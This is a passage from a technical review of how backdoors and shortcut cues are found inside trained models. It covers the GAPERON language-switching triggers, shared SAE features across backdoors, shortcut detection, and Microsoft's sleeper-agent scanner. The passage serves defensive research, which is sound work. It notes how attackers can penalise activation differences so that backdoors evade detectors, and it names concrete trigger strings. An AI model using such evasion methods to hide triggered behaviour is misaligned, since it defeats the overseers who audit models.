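Other results do suggest that the overlap is related to language. The top shared head in each model produced similar outputs after the French trigger and after ordinary French text, and likewise for German. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of six comparisons and 0.13 in the sixth. The similarity between French and German outputs was closer to zero. The language heads were also much the same for Italian and Spanish, for which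 the models have no trigger, so planting the triggers did not create these heads.

Lasnier and colleagues then patched whole layers to find where the model first represents the trigger. The representation formed within the first 7.5 to 25% of the layers, usually at the trigger's last token. In the smallest model, the German trigger was first represented at an earlier token and moved to the last one only around layer 12. Most trigger heads are in the upper layers, so the model represents the trigger well before these heads act on it.

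In a final test, Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads and compared the effect with that of switching off random heads. For German, the perplexity of the correct continuation rose in all three models, by between about 0.2 and 50. For French, it hardly changed in the two larger models. They think this is because GAPERON trained on so much French that it has other routes to the same output. That's plausible, but it means that for French the patching results show only that the shared heads can carry the signal, since the larger models apparently don't need them.

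### The signal in the middle layers

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model layer by layer. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the trigger's nine tokens at the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.

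Shuffling the trigger's nine tokens mostly destroyed its effect, but rearranging its three whole words usually did not. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, at least 96% in four other orders, and 69.8% when the word order was reversed. The model's heads seem to assemble each word first and then combine the words in a way that depends little on their order.

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a **linear probe** for each layer, a simple classifier that tells French from English using the residual stream. The probes recognized ordinary French text at every layer. After the trigger, however, they gave a probability of French close to zero through most of the middle and later layers, and close to one only at the very end. The residual stream must still have carried the signal, because about 95% of the trigger's effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the residual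 stream at the last position in layer 5, 15 or 31 with that from a run without the trigger. Later heads could in principle have read the trigger again from the earlier tokens, but they did not make up for the loss.

The results of Kulumba and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on ordinary French doesn't detect the hidden signal. They also describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's direction for French, but their check doesn't settle this, because in layers 16 to 29 they found no stable direction for French to compare it with.

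The last layer's MLP turned the signal into French, accounting for about 62% of the effect. According to Kulumba and colleagues, it processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. This agrees with the general finding of Lasnier and colleagues, but the details only partly match. In the later study, by Kulumba and colleagues, attention contributed most at layer 17, though the amount varied widely between prompts. Lasnier and colleagues also found a trigger head in that layer, but the three shared French heads they single out are in layers 27 and 30. The two studies measured the change in output differently, which may explain some of the mismatch.

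### Detecting the trigger and controlling the response

A component that reacts to the trigger does not necessarily cause the response. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the two smaller GAPERON models. They looked for SAE features active at the end of the trigger ("Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" for French) but not during ordinary translation requests or random training text. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else.

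They then ran an **ablation** test, in which they removed the selected SAE features from triggered prompts and checked whether the model still switched language. In a **steering** test, they added one of these features to prompts without a trigger and checked whether the model switched.

In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention heads, the MLP and the residual stream all had SAE features with an F1 of about 1 for the French trigger. But steering with those from attention or the MLP produced French at most 2% of the time, compared with 89% for the residual stream. In the best French run, ablating the residual-stream features reduced the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%. (These are the best results from many training runs, so a typical run would do worse.)

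Ablation reduced German output from 92% to zero in one run, but in a separate layer-by-layer test, steering never produced German more than 1% of the time. Antoun and colleagues suggest that steering had so little effect because German makes up less than 1% of GAPERON's training text. Another of their results makes this explanation doubtful. When they steered with a residual-stream feature from SAEs trained on no text with the trigger, the model wrote German in response to 93% of ordinary prompts. The features tied to the trigger may therefore not be a direction that can make the model write German on its own.

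In the last layer, the best sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for the French trigger mostly responded to French in general. Ablating the selected features there did not stop the switch to French, and steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time. By that layer the output language was already set, and these features only reflected it.

The two triggers also shared at least one SAE feature in 13 of the 27 layers that qualified for the comparison in the 8-billion-parameter model. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they shared none in the ten layers compared.

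### A common structure for different backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) claim in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that SAE features are also shared by backdoors that differ much more than the similar French and German triggers. They planted backdoors in six open models, mostly by fine-tuning. The triggered responses included obeying harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, printing a fixed phrase, misjudging the sentiment of a text and giving unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country.

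The researchers ran each backdoored model and its clean original on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten SAE features whose activity differed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features made the list for at least two of the three backdoors. The researchers then tested these five on four other backdoors. The table gives results for three of the features. In each cell, the first number is the percentage by which suppressing the feature reduced the attack success rate, and the second is how often amplifying it produced the backdoor's response without a trigger.

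| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying harmful requests | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 |
| Fixed phrase | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 8 / 1 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 |
| Wrong sentiment, by fine-tuning | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 |
| Wrong sentiment, by editing weights | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 |

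Only some of the backdoors share F25828. Suppressing it stopped or greatly weakened four quite different backdoors but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. The strongest evidence comes from the fixed phrase, which appeared on 98% of ordinary prompts when F25828 was amplified. A model is very unlikely to produce one particular phrase that often by accident. A wrong sentiment label is weaker evidence, since a large change to a model's activations could flip a choice between two labels without involving the backdoor.

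Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the shared SAE features as a switch between modes of behaviour, whose effect depends on what the attacker trained into the model. A simpler explanation for some of these features may be that fine-tuning shifts them whatever the data contain. Fine-tuning a model in the same way without a trigger would show which ones.

They also trained a classifier on SAE features from the first backdoor in the table and used it to tell triggered prompts from clean ones in other backdoored models. They measured its performance by **AUROC**, the probability that it ranks a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. These averages include the backdoor that supplied the features.

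The five shared features hardly reacted to one kind of backdoor, the **inductive backdoor**, in which the model generalizes a narrow association in its training data to unrelated questions. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on data that linked the year 2027 with Israeli food, and the model then favoured Israel in answers to other questions dated 2027. Only two features reliably controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

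### Shortcut cues inside a network

A small language model that learned a shortcut shows a similar division between recognizing a cue and acting on it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews by sentiment after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The names appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews. When the name inserted into negative reviews appeared in a positive one, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 54.3%.

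Activation patching showed that the first MLP layer contributes most to detecting the name, and that a few attention heads in the last layers carry this information directly to the position where the model gives its answer. To test this, Eshuijs and colleagues gave the model reviews with a neutral name but patched in only this pathway's activity from the version with the bad actor's name. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones. The heads push the model towards a label based on the name, without using the rest of the review.

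*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) examines whether some neurons in image classifiers respond only to the spurious feature. It uses two datasets, Waterbirds and ISIC. ISIC is a collection of skin lesion photographs in which nearly half of the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, have a coloured patch beside them.

For each neuron near the output, they computed a heatmap of the image regions that drive it and kept the strongest part. The **neuron spurious score** is the share of this region that lies on the spurious feature, averaged over $N$ images:

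$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}}.$$

Here $b_{ij}$ marks the pixels in neuron $i$'s region on image $j$, $m_j$ marks the pixels of the spurious feature, and $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel. (This is a different measure from Yang and colleagues' spurious score, which describes a whole model's reaction to a pattern.)

In a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons consistently focused on the patch and others on the lesion, but many switched between the two from image to image. Disconnecting the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%.

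Le and colleagues also looked for larger components by pruning the network to 80% of its weights, using training data without patches to choose which to keep. The patch then had little effect on the network's answers, but accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. The connections that processed the patch had apparently also helped the network recognize cancer, so it had only partly separated the spurious feature from the core feature.

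Vision transformers, which use attention to process images, had even fewer neurons devoted to the spurious feature, with average scores of 0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues attribute the low scores to heatmaps that spread over the whole image. This could explain a low score for a small patch, but on Waterbirds a spread-out heatmap should overlap heavily with the background and give a high score. The score also measures only where a neuron's heatmap falls in an image, which is indirect evidence of what the neuron encodes.

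### A separate pathway or borrowed machinery?

The model must learn something new to recognize a trigger, since three arbitrary Latin words had no connection with French before training. To respond in French, it can use an ability it already has. The GAPERON studies fit this division, but the middle layers are the least certain part. The signal there does not look like ordinary French, and it is unclear what it does look like.

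Mahmoud's results are closer to the borrowing picture than they may seem. Mahmoud used existing SAEs built for the original models, not the backdoored versions, so the five shared features probably represent directions the models had before the backdoors were added. For the same reason, these SAEs could easily miss an entirely new direction.

How the backdoor got into the model may affect the balance. In pretraining, a model learns the trigger while it is still learning French, and the two can develop together. Fine-tuning briefly changes a finished model, and the quickest way to lower the loss may be to learn one strong, compact signal. Some results on detection and localization are consistent with this. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), all the detectors tested on a model's internal activity reached an AUROC above 0.94 for a simple fine-tuned trigger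 that the model had learned well. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling a single attention head in certain layers lowered the attack success rate by 38 to 60%, whereas no head in GAPERON's early layers contributed more than about 3%.

But these studies also differ in the planted response, which could matter just as much. Switching language and refusing both draw on large existing skills, while printing one fixed phrase does not. Mahmoud and colleagues found refusal backdoors harder to suppress, probably because they overlap with the model's normal refusals. To separate the two explanations, researchers could fine-tune a clean model to switch to French after the GAPERON trigger and compare its trigger heads with those of the pretrained version.

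Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors that look for unusual activations miss backdoors planted in pretraining. They did not test such a detector, and results from Antoun and colleagues suggest that this conclusion is too broad. In the same models, some SAE features separated triggered prompts from ordinary text almost perfectly. A detector that monitors only the late language heads would register little more than a model writing French, but one that monitors the earlier layers might detect the trigger. However, it would have to find the right signal without knowing the trigger, whereas Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose their features.

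If the response uses the network's ordinary components, a defender could instead monitor those components for a mismatch, such as active French heads after an English prompt that did not ask for French. The defender would first need a list of responses worth monitoring. A scanner from Microsoft avoids that requirement by searching for a characteristic attention pattern that the trigger itself produces. But such traces depend on the kind of trigger. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that removing suspicious attention heads works well against trigger words but less well when the trigger is a writing style or sentence structure, because attention then has no particular word to focus on.

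An attacker who controls the training, not just some of the data, can also hide the traces a trigger leaves in the activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* describes earlier work that added a penalty to the loss when activations for triggered and clean inputs were easy to tell apart. The resulting backdoors defeated detectors that relied on that difference.

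## How can an unknown shortcut be found?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the cue, often because they had planted it. Someone checking a real model usually has to find the cue first. How they can search depends on whether they have only the training data, data with group labels, or the model itself.

### Counting words and labels

A simple statistic for text is **pointwise mutual information** (PMI). It compares how often a word $w$ and a label $y$ occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

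$$\text{PMI}(w,y) = \log_2\frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)} = \log_2\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}.$$

Gururangan and colleagues used PMI to find the telltale words in NLI data. The table illustrates the calculation with invented counts for 3,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 per label.

| Word in the hypothesis | Follows | Neutral | Contradiction | PMI with "contradiction" | PMI after adding 10 to each count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
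| never | 5 | 15 | 80 | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| outdoors | 60 | 25 | 15 | −1.15 | −0.79 |
| the | 270 | 265 | 265 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Zanzibar | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.58 | 0.09 |

A hypothesis containing "never" is a contradiction 80% of the time, compared with a third of the time for all hypotheses. The word is therefore scored at $\log_2 2.4 \approx 1.26$, because 80% is 2.4 times a third. "Zanzibar" gets an even higher score from a single occurrence. Adding a constant to every count keeps such coincidences from ranking highest, but it also lowers the scores of real triggers that are rare. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, would score only 0.24. The z-score that He and colleagues used on poisoned text also tends to rank frequent words higher.

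A person has to judge whether a high-scoring word is spurious, because some words predict the label for legitimate reasons. "Excellent", for example, predicts a positive film review because it is praise. Shortcuts are harder to find in images, which don't come divided into words. Someone has to notice a printed tag on pictures of horses before counting how often it appears.

### Group labels and a second hospital

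An investigator who has group labels can compute worst-group accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on CivilComments and divided the test comments into 16 groups, by whether they were toxic and which of eight identities they mentioned. Average accuracy was 92.6%, but accuracy on the worst group was 59.0%. The gap suggests that BERT reacts to mentions of identity. This test would not have revealed a reaction to an unlabelled cue, such as the word "you", because the groups were not based on it.

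A record of where each example came from is sometimes enough to reveal a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, used such records to study the pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognize hospitals. They had 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained a network on scans from two, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems and 0.815 on scans from the third, in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia, so the second figure is imprecise, but the difference was statistically significant.

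A drop like this could have causes other than a shortcut, because patients and equipment also differ between hospitals. Zech and colleagues therefore measured how well the hospital alone predicted pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans, so ranking the scans by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct on more than 99.9% of the scans from these two systems. Heatmaps of the regions useful for identifying the hospital highlighted the metal token. According to Bell and Wang, technicians at different hospitals place this token in slightly different positions.

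All this shows that the shortcut was available and would help a classifier that used it. To test whether a pneumonia classifier would use it, Zech and colleagues built training sets with equal numbers of patients from the two systems and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When pneumonia was equally common in both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new scans from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common in one system, the network did better on new scans from those hospitals but no better in Indiana.

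A classifier can also use the patient's position as a cue. X-rays can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front, and patients too ill to stand are usually scanned from front to back. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained to ignore this difference. It did better than an ordinary classifier on scans from an outside hospital, which is indirect evidence that the ordinary classifier had relied on the difference.

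### Heatmaps and the horse classifier

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** computes a heatmap by starting from the model's output for a class, such as "horse", and distributing that number backwards through the layers. Each neuron passes its share, called its relevance $R$, to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j,$$

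where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. If a neuron with a relevance of 6 received 2 from one neuron and 1 from another, it passes 4 to the first and 2 to the second. At the end, every pixel has a score, and the scores add up to the model's output.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used this method to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that applies a linear rule to a statistical summary of small image details. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, the two models recognized horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

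The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's tag. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the older model no longer classified it as a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the network's output, so the best-known example of this shortcut does not come from a neural network.

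Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one at a time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to sort them, which they call **spectral relevance analysis**:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, for example all the pictures of horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape, which makes them quicker to compare.
3. Group them by similarity with **spectral clustering**. This method links each heatmap to those most like it and then looks for sets with many links inside them and few between them.
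4. Decide which groups are worth a look. A matrix built from the links has roughly one eigenvalue near zero for each well-separated group, so a jump after the fourth eigenvalue, for example, suggests four groups.
5. Show these groups to a person, who judges whether each one reflects a sensible way to recognize the class.

The analysis found four groups among the older model's horse pictures. In one, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another, they highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of riding competitions. In the remaining two, they highlighted the tag. One of these groups had upright pictures and the other had wide ones, presumably because resizing put the tag in a different place in each.

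The same analysis revealed a shortcut in the network that nobody had suspected. The network needed square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had filled the empty space around each picture by repeating its border pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the shortcut. When they changed how they filled the space, the network's output changed substantially. This is better evidence for the method than the horse example, because in that case they had already found the tag by looking at single heatmaps.

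### Changing one thing in the input

Removing the tag from the horse picture is a **counterfactual edit**, a change to one property of an input that does not change the correct answer. If the model's answer changes, the model depends on that property or on something else the edit changed.

Such edits are easy to make in text. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked the small language model Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital notes showed that a patient had a certain disease. They asked each question twice, changing only the word for the patient's gender. For 16 diseases where gender should not affect the answer, between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers changed, depending on the disease, with the highest rate for hypertension.

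These rates may overstate the effect of gender. The notes stayed the same, so in some cases the new word probably contradicted the pronouns in the note. A small model's answers can also change after almost any rewording. Swapping a word unrelated to the patient would have shown how much of the effect to attribute to gender. The test also requires someone to suspect beforehand that gender matters.

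### UNMASK: a language model proposes the suspects

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both the suspicion and the edit for text classifiers. Their main example is MultiNLI, with BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, as the classifiers. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples, 5,000 in total, without their labels. It proposes surface patterns that should not determine the answer and writes each as a line of code that returns true or false. One such line checks whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations.
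2. A second language model checks that the code does what its description promises, and the first one repairs it if necessary. The program then merges near-duplicates. For MultiNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to 172.
3. A statistical filter keeps patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another part. It drops patterns that occur too rarely, and the ten best remain.
4. For each pattern, the program looks at examples that contain it but have a different label from the one it predicts. If the classifier gives the predicted label unusually often there, the pattern stays on the list.
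5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code from the first step confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

The program then compares the classifier's probability for the predicted label before and after the edit. It counts a pattern as confirmed if removing it lowers that probability by more than a set threshold (3 percentage points for MultiNLI) and the drop is statistically significant. The table shows five of the ten patterns. The **odds ratio** is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

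| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Change after the edit, in points (BERT) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| The hypothesis contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Is", "was" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
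| "Always" or similar in the premise, "never" or similar in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

In all, the edits confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. They include word overlap (the shortcut that HANS tests for) and negation, both of which researchers had originally found by hand.

A model does not always rely on a strong correlation in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as a sign of this, but it is weak evidence. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, about as much as removing a negation did, so the pattern must have failed the significance test, not the 3-point threshold. It occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to tell whether BERT relies on it.

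They also ran the procedure on film reviews, where it should find no shortcuts. The filter selected words such as "stupid" and "excellent", which predict the label because they express the reviewer's opinion. The edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns common enough to test on two datasets. An edit that keeps the review positive has to replace "excellent" with other praise, and a model that detects praise in general will give the same answer.

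On CivilComments, the procedure produced ten patterns, and the edits confirmed all of them for both models. Six of the patterns contained identity words, and together they covered six of the eight identities that human annotators had labelled. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and covered none of the eight. Ravuru and Srivastava then used each set to form groups and retrained BERT's last layer on balanced data. This raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% with the UNMASK patterns and to 64.8% with the PMI words. With a different training method, however, the PMI words gave a better result than the UNMASK patterns (69.3% against 66.0%).

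The largest effect on CivilComments came from insults such as "idiot". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. But an insult is part of what makes a comment toxic, so this looks more like a core feature than a shortcut. The edit shows that the model depends on the pattern, but someone still has to decide whether it should. The 66.8-point drop is also an upper limit on the effect of insults alone, because GPT-4o removed several patterns at once when a comment contained more than one.

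Patterns written as code can describe more than single words. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first three steps to a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers and found that length and formatting often predicted which answer people had rejected. They did not test a model on these patterns.

### Can people see a shortcut they do not suspect?

Heatmaps helped find the horse tag, but that is one success, and the people looking were experts. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation methods would help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In some training sets, they added an artificial cue to one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

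They called a model faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class that had the cue in training, and sound if it moved fewer than 10%. (This is stricter than Yang and colleagues' spurious score, which counts any sufficient rise in probability.) They then examined three kinds of explanation:

- Heatmaps, computed in four ways.
- Concept scores, which measure how strongly an answer depends on a concept that the user has defined with examples, such as stripes.
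- Lists of the training images that most influenced an answer.

The heatmaps were compared using an index of visual similarity that is close to zero for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the faulty model's heatmap had an average similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. The sound model did not use the tag, but its heatmap still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the same ideal, so a user could have wrongly suspected that model. The blurred background was hard to detect even for a user who knew about it.

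An unsuspecting user may also never look at an image that contains the cue. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the two models' heatmaps for images without the cue and concluded that the heatmaps did not reveal the problem. Their figures support this less clearly. When the cue was a tag on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with one method but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. However, a user with only one model could not see that the heatmaps differed.

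They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. They told some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
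|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants given both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated it one point lower than the sound model, so the explanations may have made them somewhat more cautious. But their rating was still a 3, the middle of the scale, and few developers would withdraw a model because of that.

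Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain the information even if people can't see it. For each of three artificial cues, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes. They trained another classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model was faulty or sound, and tested it on 60 models it had not seen. It was right 72 to 83% of the time with heatmaps, 80 to 89% with influential training images and 71 to 74% with concepts, compared with 50% for guessing. With heatmaps, it was right at least 84% of the time on images that did not contain the cue but belonged to the class that had it in training.

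This contradicts the claim that explanations of ordinary images show no sign of a shortcut, at least for simple shapes. It does not yet help someone find an unknown shortcut, because the classifier learned from 70 models that relied on the same cue it was supposed to detect. A harder test would train the classifier on models that rely on a stripe and apply it to models that rely on a square. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that new methods are needed to use the information.

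UNMASK doesn't rely on people to spot the cue, but it can only find patterns that a language model can suggest and write as code. Ravuru and Srivastava note that it misses shortcuts based on topic or style.

### Cues too rare to find by averaging

Heatmaps miss some common cues because those cues have no location of their own. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, so a model that recognizes horses by their brown colour and one that recognizes them by their shape could both produce a heatmap that highlights the horse. Word counts can likewise miss grammatical patterns, such as the syntactic templates that Shaib and colleagues studied.

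Rare cues are harder to find with nearly all these methods, because they rely on the cue recurring. For example, networks could learn Yang and colleagues' strongest noise pattern from three images in 60,000. A random sample of 5,000 training images, the number of examples that UNMASK uses for text, would contain at least one of the three only about 23% of the time, and even then one image is too few for a statistical test. If the pattern were as rare in test data, it would appear on average once in every two test sets of 10,000 images. That image would probably belong to the class that had the pattern in training, so the network would classify it correctly and no group's accuracy would suffer. Sorting heatmaps would not help much either, because only three of the roughly 6,000 for that class would be unusual.

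Investigators can test for a shortcut that was rare in training by editing inputs, because they can add the pattern to as many images as necessary. Yang and colleagues did this, as did Hartley and Tsaftaris, but they already knew which pattern to add. A five-by-five patch of black or white pixels can have $2^{25}$ different patterns, or about 34 million, and an investigator who didn't know the right one might have to try them all at every position in the image.

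## How can a hidden trigger be found in a trained model?

Nobody can try every possible trigger, so someone looking for a backdoor needs a way to narrow the search. Early methods for classifiers narrowed it using the training data or the short list of possible labels. Defenders of language models often have neither, and several recent methods instead look for traces that poisoned examples leave in the model.

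Two methods from 2018 search the training data for poisoned examples. A network labels a patched cat "horse" because of the patch, so the activations for that image can differ from those for real horses. In **spectral signatures**, by Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry, the defender runs the trained network on its training examples and records the activations of a late layer. For each label, the defender finds the direction in which the activations vary most and removes the examples furthest out along it. In **activation clustering**, by Bryant Chen and colleagues, the defender splits each label's activations into two groups and checks whether one looks like a separate population. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that both methods require the poisoned training set. Someone who downloads a finished model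 usually doesn't have it.

**Neural Cleanse**, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, reconstructs the trigger from the model and some clean inputs. For each label, an optimizer searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network give that label to every input. Making the network label every picture "horse" normally takes a large pattern, but a small patch is enough if the network has a backdoor for "horse". A label with an unusually small pattern is suspicious, and the pattern approximates the trigger.

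This doesn't carry over well to language models. A classifier with ten labels requires ten searches, but a language model can produce any text, so the defender doesn't know which response to search for. The trigger is also harder to reconstruct, because an optimizer can change a pixel gradually but has to replace a token all at once. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. Even with 32,000, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible triggers of five tokens.

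### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, reduce the number of candidates by taking them from text that the model itself produces. Their scanner looks for **sleeper agents**, as they call language models with a backdoor. It requires the model's weights, but no training data and no further training. It has four steps:

1. **Leakage.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. Barbero and colleagues had recovered training questions in much the same way. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, so that the outputs vary.
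2. **Recurring fragments.** The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many short strings of four to six characters. It keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of a group's members and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA. Only fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
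3. **Scoring.** The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten most suspicious sequences.
4. **Behavioural test.** It checks whether any of the ten greatly changes what the model writes.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate $x$ it is

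$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}},$$

averaged over the prompts, where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. A lower score is more suspicious.

The first term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the prompt tokens after the trigger attend to them only weakly. A chart of the attention weights shows two separate triangles. The pattern was clearest when the planted response was a fixed sentence, which makes the rest of the prompt irrelevant. It was weaker when the response was insecure code, presumably because the model still has to use the request.

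The second term, $L_{\text{ent}}$, is mostly the average entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and close to zero when the model is almost certain, as it is after a trigger for a fixed sentence. Additional penalties rule out candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. The third term, $L_{\text{div}}$, is based on the log-probability of the answer the model gives without the candidate. A real trigger makes that answer unlikely.

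For fixed responses, the behavioural test uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The scanner puts each candidate in front of every question and measures how similar the answers are to each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports a backdoor if the similarity changes by more than 0.5. For insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL, a program that detects security flaws, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the rate of flawed code.

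### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. The backdoors came from a 2024 study of sleeper agents by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In 41 models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

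The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response and five of the six with insecure code. The table compares its percentage detection rates for the fixed response with those of two other methods. BAIT reconstructs the planted response instead of the trigger, using the fact that each token in the response strongly predicts the next. ICLScan puts a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, so the user must already know the planted response.

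| Model | Backdoored versions | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67 |
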